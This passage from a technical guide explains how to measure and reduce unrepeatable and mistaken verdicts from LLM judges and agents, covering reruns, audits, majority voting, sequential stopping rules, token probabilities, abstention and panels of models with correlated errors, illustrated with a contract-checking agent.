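Most of these experiments did not use a model as judge. Unit tests scored the programming agents, and fixed programs scored the medical and planning ones. Yagubyan and Mehta matched text against rules, and Khatchadourian compared decisions with one another. The variation therefore came from the agent's own model, whose choice of next step can redirect a run just as a verdict can. *MemCode* did use a model as judge, but each of its six runs repeated fact extraction, answering and judging together, so the judge's contribution can't be isolated from the totals.

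To isolate the judge's effect, researchers save finished runs and have the judge score them again. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of judges for phone-operating agents, verdicts changed on six of 100 saved runs in one test and on four in another when the judge scored each run three times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured success rates for agents that work with images and tools. When the judge rescored fixed runs, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When the researchers reran the agents from scratch, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. These figures are too rough to rank because each comes from three repeats and the GPT-5.4 settings differed, but the judge's share of the variation was clearly not negligible.

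In other tests, the judge ranges from a minor source of unrepeatable results to the main one. For voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) attributes 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance in judge-graded scores to the judge, and 40.4% to 80.4% to changes in the agent's behaviour between trials. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) had a judge rate web pages written by two models and found that the scoring was the main obstacle to repeatable results for one of the models.

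In all four tests, the judge scores a run after it has ended. The contract agent's judge works during the run, so its verdicts also change what the agent does next. Rescoring finished runs can't measure that effect. An engineer could measure it by restoring a saved run just before clause 17, forcing "yes" in some continuations and "no" in others, and comparing the emails and approvals that follow. Running several continuations for each verdict would also show how much the runs differ when the verdict is the same.

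### Tests, audits and investigations

Programmers often test software by comparing today's output with yesterday's. With a 2% rate of rare verdicts, such a test on the contract checker's 40 verdicts would fail about 80% of the time even if nobody had changed the program. A better test checks rules that should hold on every run, such as never emailing a supplier without a lawyer's approval, and counts violations over many runs. The unstable cases may be few. In *ContractBench* (2026), a test of software agents unrelated to legal contracts, 86.6% of combinations of model and task gave identical results over repeated runs at temperature zero, and eight tasks accounted for most of the variation. An engineer who finds such tasks can concentrate the extra runs on them.

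Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than most developers use. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they measured, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine full benchmark runs per version, and detecting one point takes 36. In Mehta's data, ranking the four models from a single run per question would have put them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

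An auditor, by contrast, needs to know what one particular run did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that changing sequences of actions make it harder to audit an agent for compliance. She can't infer much about one run from an approved example of another, so the program has to record every run in full, including the inputs and results of each tool call. These records can be wrong. Khatchadourian's own logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left the setting out and the models had used their default. The software had also rewritten the logs for cases with changing decisions, leaving the lists of tool results empty, which removed the evidence from the cases that most needed explaining.

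Suppose an investigator looking into a wrongly approved contract reruns the agent, and the judge returns "yes" for clause 17 where the log has "no". The log could still be right, and the fault could still be there. If the judge returns "no" for this clause in 2% of runs, she would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Bit-exact inference would spare her these reruns, but only if the company was already using it when the agent approved the contract.

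She can instead reconstruct the original run by feeding the saved verdicts back into the program. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on agents that develop trading strategies. The researchers reran the validation and market simulations but reused the judge's saved proposal instead of asking for a new one. They had a model act as auditor, with a limited number of lookups. All 44 runs could be reconstructed when the records were ordered by stage and linked to each other, but none could when the same files were in no particular order or when only the final ones were available.

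A reconstruction shows which verdict led to the approval, but not how often the judge would return that verdict. The investigator can estimate this by sending the saved prompt for clause 17 to the same model many times, which takes far less compute than rerunning the whole agent. If she reruns the agent, she has to choose between live tools and saved responses. Live tools may return newer data than the original run had. Saved responses avoid that problem, but they fail if the agent takes a different branch and requests data that wasn't recorded.

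## Asking the same model several times and taking a vote

If the judge returns "yes" for clause 17 in seven calls out of ten, an engineer can make several calls and act on the more common verdict. Whether this helps depends on p, the probability that a single call gives the right verdict on that question. Assume that the calls are independent. The majority of three calls is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For any odd number of calls N, the engineer adds up the probabilities of every count of right verdicts above half:

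P(majority is right) = sum of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from (N + 1)/2 to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N calls are right.

| Calls | p = 80% | p = 55% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 57% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 59% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 63% | 25% |

If each call is right 55% of the time, voting helps, but it takes about 270 calls for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Every extra pair of calls makes the majority less likely to be right if each call is right only 40% of the time.

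Voting can make the contract checker much more reliable if the judge's errors vary randomly from one call to the next. A judge with a 98% chance of being right each time it checks a clause gets all 40 clauses right in 45% of contracts, and taking the majority of three votes per clause raises this to 95%. A judge that is always right on 98% of clauses and always wrong on the other 2% has the same average accuracy, but three votes leave the figure at 45% because each vote repeats the same errors.

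*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies voting to a yes-or-no judge that picks out right answers from a set of candidates. The analysis assumes that the judge has one fixed chance of accepting a right answer and another of accepting a wrong one. Each call uses a fresh context so that no verdict can influence the next. The judge in the company's drafting tool accepts 90% of right clauses and 5% of wrong ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a vote of three would change these rates to 97.2% and 0.7%, and the share of accepted clauses that are right would rise from 67% to 94%. But a fresh context doesn't justify assuming fixed rates, because every call still reads the same clause. If the clause's wording misleads the model most of the time, most of the votes will be wrong.

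### Lies, noise and repetition

Mathematicians studied unreliable answers long before language models existed. In a game that Alfréd Rényi described in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam later rediscovered, a player has to identify one of a million objects by asking yes-or-no questions, and one of the answers may be a lie. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. With one possible lie, asking every question twice, and a third time for the one pair of answers that may disagree, takes at most 41 questions, but the best strategy needs only 25. With q questions, each object can produce q + 1 patterns of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Patterns for different objects must differ, so 2^q has to be at least a million times q + 1, and the smallest q that satisfies this is 25.

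The game limits the number of lies, but a language model can be wrong any number of times. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) instead assumes that each answer is right with a probability above one half, that errors are independent, and that the program may repeat a question any number of times. The simplest remedy is to repeat every question and take a vote. If all N answers must be right with probability at least 1 − δ, each vote may fail with probability at most δ/N, and the number of repeats per question grows with the logarithm of N/δ. Suppose the company wants all 40 verdicts right in 95% of contracts and the judge is right 80% of the time on every clause. Each vote may then fail at most once in 800 times, which takes 21 calls per clause, or 840 per contract.

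Feige and colleagues proved that for some tasks, the number of calls per clause doesn't have to grow with the length of the contract. To decide only whether any clause is uncapped, for example, the program can drop a clause that looks capped after a few calls and save the long series for clauses that get a "yes". The number of calls per clause does have to grow if the program must decide whether the number of uncapped clauses is even, because a single mistake reverses the answer. Listing every uncapped clause takes at least as many calls, since the list would also settle that question. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) proved in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* that the extra calls are also unavoidable when a program asks about individual links in a network to find out whether a path joins two points. A checker would need the extra calls too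 if it traced a chain of references from clause 17 to clause 31 by asking the judge which clauses refer to which.

Programs that choose the best of many candidates can also use fewer calls. Suppose the drafting tool has 64 candidates and runs a knockout tournament in which the judge picks the best candidate 80% of the time in each comparison. With one comparison per match, the best candidate wins the tournament 26% of the time. Three comparisons per match raise this to 52% and take 189 calls. Feige and colleagues describe a better schedule, with one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Late rounds have few matches, so the extra comparisons there add few calls. This schedule takes 177 calls, and the best candidate wins 63% of the time.

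Most of these savings need a program that uses earlier verdicts to decide what to ask next. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* that when a program fixes all its calls in advance, even checking whether any clause is uncapped takes more calls per clause as the contract gets longer.

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies ranking when comparisons cannot be repeated, as in a football league where each pair of teams plays only once and the better team wins somewhat more than half the time. No program can recover the true ranking in this case, because the only direct evidence about two neighbouring teams is a single noisy result. The ranking that contradicts the fewest results is still close to the true one. With high probability, it places no team wrong by more than a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number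 of teams. If matches can be replayed, a program can recover the exact order. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that for long lists and a 10% error rate, this takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons as sorting without errors.

If verdicts are cached, or the judge is bit-exact at temperature zero, a second call returns the first verdict. The program is then like the football league, which gets only one result from each match. The league table is still roughly right because each team's place depends on many matches whose errors are independent. But the contract checker depends on a single question, whether clause 17 is uncapped, so no other verdicts can offset an error.

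### When the majority is wrong

Every guarantee for repeated questions requires the right answer to be the more likely one. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, give a formal account of what happens when it isn't. They study programs that learn an automaton, a simple machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The program learns by asking a model *membership queries*, which are questions about whether a particular string belongs to the set that the automaton should accept. Let π be the complete prompt, including instructions and examples, let w be the string it asks about, and let M(w) be the correct answer. The probability of a right answer is:

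p*(π) = Pr[the model's answer to π equals M(w)]

The prompt produces a persistent error if p*(π) < 1/2. In this case, the share of right answers approaches p*(π) as the number of calls grows, by the law of large numbers, so the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1.

To test whether such errors occur in practice, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three. They asked about each number 30 times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.9. On several numbers the model was right in fewer than half of the calls, so a vote would settle on the wrong answer. Thirty calls are too few to classify close cases, because 12 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from 23% to 59%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer one would probably make few mistakes on this task. Still, the experiment shows that p* can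 differ widely between questions that look alike and come from the same simple rule.

Whether an error counts as persistent or varying is defined for a particular prompt. If the company rewords its question about uncapped liability, p* changes, and a persistent error on clause 17 may become a varying one or disappear. The reverse can happen on another clause.

Judges also make persistent errors in realistic work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a research report or a coding agent's log meets a stated criterion. Majority voting improved the verdicts, but each extra vote helped less than the one before. Across nine repeated runs, the judge was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. A vote of nine was always wrong on these criteria, because the same nine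 runs were used to select them. A single vote was right 10.5% of the time, which suggests that most of these errors were persistent rather than random. Some may be mistakes in the labels, since the two groups of human annotators agreed on only 90.4% of cases before resolving their differences.

In practice, a judge is likely to face a mixture of questions. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on 90 questions out of 100 and a 30% chance on the other ten. A single call is right 88.5% of the time. With unlimited votes, the judge gets all of the 90 right and all of the other ten wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. Five votes reach 91.5%, because they correct nearly all the errors on the 90 and still get some of the other ten right. With 11 votes, accuracy falls to 90.8%. An engineer who tested three and five votes and then added more, expecting further improvement, would end up with a less accurate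 judge.

### Stopping at a sufficient lead

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes calls on easy questions. If the first four verdicts on a clause are all "no", a fifth can't change the majority. Gu and Xu describe an older method that decides after each call whether to make another. The program starts with even odds, updates them by Bayes' rule after each call, and stops when the probability of one verdict exceeds 1 − δ. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.8/0.2, or four, and each "no" divides them by four. Votes of two to nil and seven to five both give odds of 16 to 1. Only the lead matters, so the program can stop when one verdict is k votes ahead.

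This is a case of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test compares how probable the observations are under two hypotheses and stops when the ratio is large enough. For two possible verdicts, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is:

success = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When the final verdict is nearly certain to be right, a vote that stops at a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) calls on average, where p is the accuracy of each call. At 80% per call, a lead of two is right 94% of the time and takes 2.9 calls on average. A fixed vote needs five calls for the same accuracy, or 3.6 on average if it stops once three verdicts agree. For the company that wanted all 40 verdicts right in 95% of contracts, a lead of five is enough, and it reduces the average number of calls per contract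 from 840 to about 333.

Starting from even odds is wrong for this company, because only about three of its 40 clauses are uncapped. Before the judge reads anything, the odds are about 12 to 1 against "yes", so a "yes" that is two votes ahead has a probability of only 56%, not 94%. That is a good reason to show the clause to a lawyer, but the answer is still too uncertain to be a strong basis for deriving further facts.

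The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows p and that it is the same for every clause. A common alternative treats every value of p as equally likely at first. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains that this rule computes the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead if sampling went on forever, and stops when that probability is high enough. The decision to stop then depends on the total number of votes as well as the size of the lead. A two-vote lead gives 87.5% at two to nil but only 71% at seven to five, because such an even split suggests that the judge's answers to that question are close to random. With a threshold of 95%, the program can stop at four to nil or six to one.

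However, the threshold doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate, because the program checks it after every call and so has many chances to stop on the wrong verdict by luck. If the model gives the more common verdict 55% of the time, the program stops on the other one at 4–0 or 6–1 in 5.9% of cases, and later stops can add more errors. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) makes the same point and describes a stricter rule whose error bound holds no matter when the program stops.

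If a third verdict such as "tie" is possible, the right verdict can win without a majority, for example with 45% of the answers against 30% and 25% for the other two. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the most common of m possible answers wins a vote of N calls with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2), where γ is its margin over the runner-up, here 0.15. Some rules stop sampling only when an answer is shown to have more than half of the total, so they would never stop on the leading verdict in this example. The test in *CITE* (2026) only has to show that one answer is more common than each of the others. *ConSol* (2025) more simply applies Wald's test to just the two leading answers.

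### A million steps without a mistake

Even a small error rate makes a very long task likely to fail, but requiring the winning answer to lead by a few votes can fix this if the model's errors vary between calls. With 99% accuracy per call, a program that makes one call per step has practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. Requiring a lead of three votes at each step raises that chance to about 36%, and requiring four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

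*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the current position, the previous move and the full strategy, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long responses were wrong about 10% of the time and short ones about 0.1% of the time. MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

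The formula implies that a lead of three gives a 95% chance of a perfect run only if the model is right at least 99.64% of the time on each step. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of steps before choosing one. Each step of the run needed at least three calls, for a total of more than three million, and most steps needed only three. Even with these repeated calls, a cheap model cost less than a reasoning model that never erred would have.

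The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every step, which was only approximately true. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini answered 10,000 sampled steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious responses removed many of these double errors. One step took 18 votes. In two sample responses for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Both responses proposed the same wrong move but described different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the wrong move and made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

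MAKER's votes choose actions in a puzzle with known rules. The model already has the strategy, every step has exactly one right answer, and a few lines of ordinary code could produce it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle to study reliable execution, leaving open how well the method works when a model has to devise the strategy. Contract clauses vary far more than the puzzle's moves, and voting will probably give the wrong answer to any question with p below one half. A larger required lead makes voting more reliable when p is above one half but less reliable when it is below. If just one of the million steps had a 40% success rate, a required lead of four votes would get that step right only 16% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 2% of the time.

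### Reading the probability directly

Sampling is a slow way to measure something that the model has already computed. When the judge answers in one word, it assigns a probability to every token before the sampler picks one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns these into a single number:

p(yes) = total probability of the "yes" tokens / total probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens

The token probabilities need to be summed for each verdict because the same verdict can begin with several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES". One call then gives the verdict's probability exactly, up to rounding, whereas seven "yes" verdicts in ten calls are compatible with a true probability from 35% to 93%. Measuring a 70% probability to within five points by sampling would take more than 300 calls.

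For a yes-or-no question, comparing p(yes) with 50% gives the verdict that unlimited voting would give, and p(yes) also shows how close the vote would be. If the judge gives scores, taking the mean of the probabilities can give a different result from voting. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 3 has a most likely score of 4 and a mean of 3.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the most likely score with the mean in 120 combinations of model and setting, and the mean was more accurate in 92.

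This shortcut mostly fails for a judge that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the judge states it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use token probabilities to find out whether judges had seriously considered a verdict they did not give. The judges had to give their reasoning first, and the study concluded that the verdict token only transcribes a decision already made in the text. If a judge reaches "yes" on clause 17 in seven runs out of ten, each run may still end with a probability near 100% for its own verdict, so the program has to sample several chains of reasoning to discover the split. It can still read the probabilities at the end of each chain, as *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) does to reduce the number of runs it needs.

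With an open model, a program can sometimes avoid sampling altogether. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response has some property. The program searches a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and separately adds up the probabilities of the finished responses that have the property and those that lack it. Suppose it has found "yes" responses with a total probability of 60% and "no" responses with 25%. The probability of "yes" must then lie between 60% and 75%, so "yes" would win a vote over unlimited samples. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether responses leaked private data or contained insecure code, among other properties. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so for reasoning models they sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer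 that followed it.

Both approaches can be unavailable. Repeated calls are useless if the answers are cached or the judge always gives identical output for the same input. Reading probabilities requires a provider that returns them, and some return only the 20 most probable tokens. A company that can use neither approach has to reword the question, ask another model or consult a person. Even when probabilities are available, they don't protect against persistent errors. If the judge misunderstands clause 17, it may appear confident in the wrong verdict, with p(yes) at 3% when the correct answer is yes.

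### When to stop, abstain or escalate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, add to voting the option of giving no answer. Their program can stop early with an answer, make all its allowed calls and take the majority, or give no answer because the allowed calls are too few to separate the top two answers. Close questions need many calls under any rule. For two possible answers, they prove that the average number of calls must grow at least with the inverse square of the gap between the answers' probabilities, so halving the gap quadruples that minimum. When the program gives no answer, they suggest that the operator allow more calls, switch models or ask a person.

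They tested the rule on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. On the easier set, the rule used 22.3% fewer calls than a fixed vote of eight and left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. On the harder set, 82.5% of its answers were right, but it left about half of the difficult questions unanswered. These results come from a practical version of the rule without a guarantee. The version with a proven error bound needs more calls than the experiment allowed. That bound limits only the chance of missing the model's most common answer, which may itself be wrong.

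Letting the program refuse to answer can reduce errors on the earlier mixture of 90 easy and ten misleading questions. Suppose it stops when one verdict is three votes ahead and refuses if this hasn't happened after five calls. It then answers about 88.6 of the 100 questions correctly and 5.6 wrongly, and refuses 5.8. A plain vote of five gives 8.5 wrong answers, so refusing prevents about three errors but leaves about six questions for a person. About four of the refused questions are misleading ones, on which the judge is usually wrong. More calls would turn most of those four into wrong answers, so in this case a person should take over.

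The contract company could combine these results into the following procedure:

1. Take the share of persistent errors from the tests on labelled clauses. If that share alone is more than the company can accept, it should change the question or the model, or have a lawyer read the clauses. More calls will not help.
2. Set a separate lead for each verdict. A lead of two is enough for "yes", but the greater harm from false accepts justifies a lead of three for "no".
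3. Stop after seven calls and send any clause without a sufficient lead to the lawyer. Raise the limit only if the judge is usually right on the labelled clauses that reach it.
4. Give the lawyer a random sample of the clauses on which every call returned "no", since a persistent error can produce perfect agreement. If the lawyer checks 60 such clauses and finds no mistake, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them are wrong. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300.

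## Panels of different models and the errors they share

If the judge usually gets clause 17 wrong, more votes from the same judge will only confirm the error. The company could instead ask several different models and act on the majority verdict. Models from different developers might misread different clauses, so if one overlooked the confidentiality exception, the others could outvote it.

### Condorcet's theorem

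The mathematical case for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that decides between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each member has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, that p is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is always more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated calls to one model, so voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half.

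Errors are independent if learning that one judge is wrong about a clause doesn't change the probability that another is wrong about it. If two judges make independent errors and each gets 10% of clauses wrong, both will be wrong on 1%. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence, since an awkward sentence can mislead both models, and both may have learned the same misconception from similar training text.

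Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. Across all the clauses in the contract checker example, the judges are right more often than not, but their errors cluster on the badly worded clauses and so are not independent. If we consider only clause 17, the wording no longer varies and the judges' errors may well be independent, but each judge may be wrong more often than right.

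### How many judges a panel is worth

To measure *error correlation*, written rho, an engineer scores every verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then computes the ordinary correlation between two judges' scores. For two judges with the same error rate e:

rho = (share of clauses both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If two judges are each wrong on 10% of clauses, both are wrong on 1% of clauses when the correlation between their errors, rho, is 0, on 4.6% when it is 0.4, and on 10% when it is 1.

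Correlation makes extra judges less useful. If v is the variance of one judge's scores, the average of n independent judges has variance v/n, but the average of n correlated judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)rho)/n. The *effective number* of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)rho)

Nine judges with a rho of 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about two, independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/rho, which is 2.5 here, however many judges the company adds. The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

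### From correlation to accuracy

The effective number doesn't say how often the majority will be right. For that, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a beta-binomial model. It gives each question its own probability q that a vote on it is right, and lets q vary between questions according to a beta distribution. Two numbers set the shape of that distribution:

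a = ps and b = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/rho − 1

Here p is the average accuracy of a single judge. A high rho makes s small, which pushes q towards 0 or 1, so that the judges tend to be right together or wrong together. For a panel of three:

P(all three right) = a(a + 1)(a + 2) / (s(s + 1)(s + 2))

P(exactly two right) = 3a(a + 1)b / (s(s + 1)(s + 2))

With p = 0.8 and rho = 0.4, s is 1.5, a is 1.2 and b is 0.3. The two probabilities are 64.4% and 18.1%, so the majority is right 82.5% of the time.

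| Judges | Majority right, rho = 0 | Majority right, rho = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 9 | 98% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

The last column stops at 85% because q is below one half on about 15% of questions, and the panel as a whole persistently gets those questions wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on juries made by sampling one judge several times at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges, predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by only 0.8 when they used the beta-binomial model. Rho ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and from 0.66 to 0.71 for those from MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The gain from one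 vote to five is eight answers, which could easily be chance. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43, because its accuracy with one vote was below one half.

Juries of different models, all using the same prompt, also fell short of the accuracy that independence predicts.

### Nine judges and 32 judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the errors shared by nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between judges' errors (rho) averaged 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items,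 while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

Kohli repeated the test on sentence pairs from another collection (SNLI), on a choice between two explanations of an event (AlphaNLI), and on a choice between two chatbot responses (RewardBench). The last column of the table gives the panel's estimated accuracy if its members had made the same number of errors independently.

| Test | Effective judges | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
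|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best judges mostly failed on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised rho to 0.46. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating and correcting for each judge's typical mistakes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

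A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on items from the same three human-labelled collections. By the same formula, the 32 models counted as 2.0 to 2.2.

Most of Kohli's judges are old, but newer ones share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared Jev, a decision model that writes no text, with three language models from 2026. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Juries that took the median verdict never significantly outperformed the most accurate single judge.

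### When a jury does worse than its best member

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its judges rated the plausibility of events described in sentences written for psychology experiments. The hardest category was somewhat implausible events, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. *STRIVE* divided 11 judges into a stronger and a weaker group and simulated a majority vote in each. In the weaker group, the majority vote was right on 33% of these items, while the best single judge was right on 47%. In the stronger group, the majority vote also scored nine points below the best judge.

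Baghel and colleagues blame correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.49 within the stronger group. A simpler explanation for the weaker group is that even its best member was wrong more often than right, in which case Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will hurt. The test had only 30 items, and the 11 judges were six models with their reasoning switched on or off. All 11 disagreed with the human label on five items, but people also disagreed with one another more in this category than in any other.

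### The case for panels

Other evidence favours panels. Verga and colleagues proposed panels of small, diverse models in 2024 and, as Kohli recounts, found that these panels outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Such panels can also cost less, and they dilute the preferences of any one model family. That dilution matters because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that the mix of families on a panel affects which of two answers wins.

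The two sets of findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel scored 72.0%. The panel was 4.5 points better than the average judge, about the same as the best judge, and 22 points worse than a panel with independent errors. A company without labelled clauses can't tell which judge is best, so a panel protects it from picking a bad one. Once it has labels, it can find the best judge and may not need the others.

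Polling different models also seems to give more independent judgments than calling one model repeatedly. Nine repeated votes from MiniMax would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges at the correlations Yang and colleagues measured, compared with 2.2 for Kohli's nine models. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

The low effective numbers also depend partly on how the studies define an error. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose one label, 30 choose a second and 10 choose a third. A judge that chooses the second label gets the same error score as one that chooses the third. If all 32 judges choose the second, the formula counts 32 shared errors, even though 30 of the 100 people chose that label too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed in 62 of those cases.

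Li and colleagues therefore compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human labels. The 32 judges matched that spread as closely as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would. A second measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human labels were, put the panel at 4.2 to 6.5 people. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, their effective number was only 4.0 to 5.8, although the draws had nothing in common except the item. Contested items therefore lower the effective number for people too, but they explain only part of the correlation among models.

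Shared errors also appear where the right answer doesn't depend on opinion. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked judges to predict from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had done better with real visitors. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but their agreement with the real results was only about 0.2. A panel of 16 votes was worth about two independent votes. In one case, all 36 votes from two panels favored an interactive introduction, but the plain sign-up page had won. Dooskin suggests that the models had learned the same folk wisdom about web design. Fifteen human experts did no better than chance and were worth about 1.8 independent votes, so screenshots may contain too little information to predict the winner. The report comes from a company that sells such predictions.

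### When one vote decides

Adding a different kind of evidence is an obvious remedy for shared errors. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this with seven judges that decided whether programs were correct without running them. Each program's full set of tests determined the right answer. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of those tests. The panel's effective number barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

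Replacing one of seven votes can reverse a 4–3 decision but not a 5–2 decision, so the whole improvement came from the 16.2% of programs on which the panel had split 4–3. Shu calls these cases *pivotal*. The panel was right on only 62.1% of them, while the partial tests were right on 81.7%.

Which vote the program replaces also matters. If it picks a judge at random, it removes one of the four majority votes only four times in seven, for a gain of 11.2 percentage points on the pivotal cases. If it always replaces a majority vote, the tests settle every 4–3 decision. The gain on the pivotal cases then rises to 19.6 points, and the panel's overall accuracy rises to 85.6%.

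In one example, a program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It used the correct formula, 18 × 10^(n − 2), with a special case for n = 1. Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one after deriving a wrong formula. Running the tests reversed the decision, because test results don't depend on how convincing a derivation sounds.

The effective number averages over all the programs and gives no special weight to the close votes where a check can change the outcome. An engineer who looked only at that average would conclude that the tests had added nothing. Shu recommends reporting a check's effect separately for each voting margin. If the check is expensive to run, calling it only on 4–3 votes saves money without changing any decisions. Shu notes that an earlier system did something similar, calling a theorem prover when five models split three to two.

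Most of the panel's 569 errors were still outside the pivotal cases. In 370 of them the margin was 5–2 or wider, so replacing one vote could not correct the result. The partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best judge 87.2%, so both outperformed every version of the panel. The tests had an unusual advantage because they were a subset of the tests that defined the right answer, so they could pass a faulty program but never reject a correct one. A check that could also reject correct programs might help less.

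### Choosing a panel

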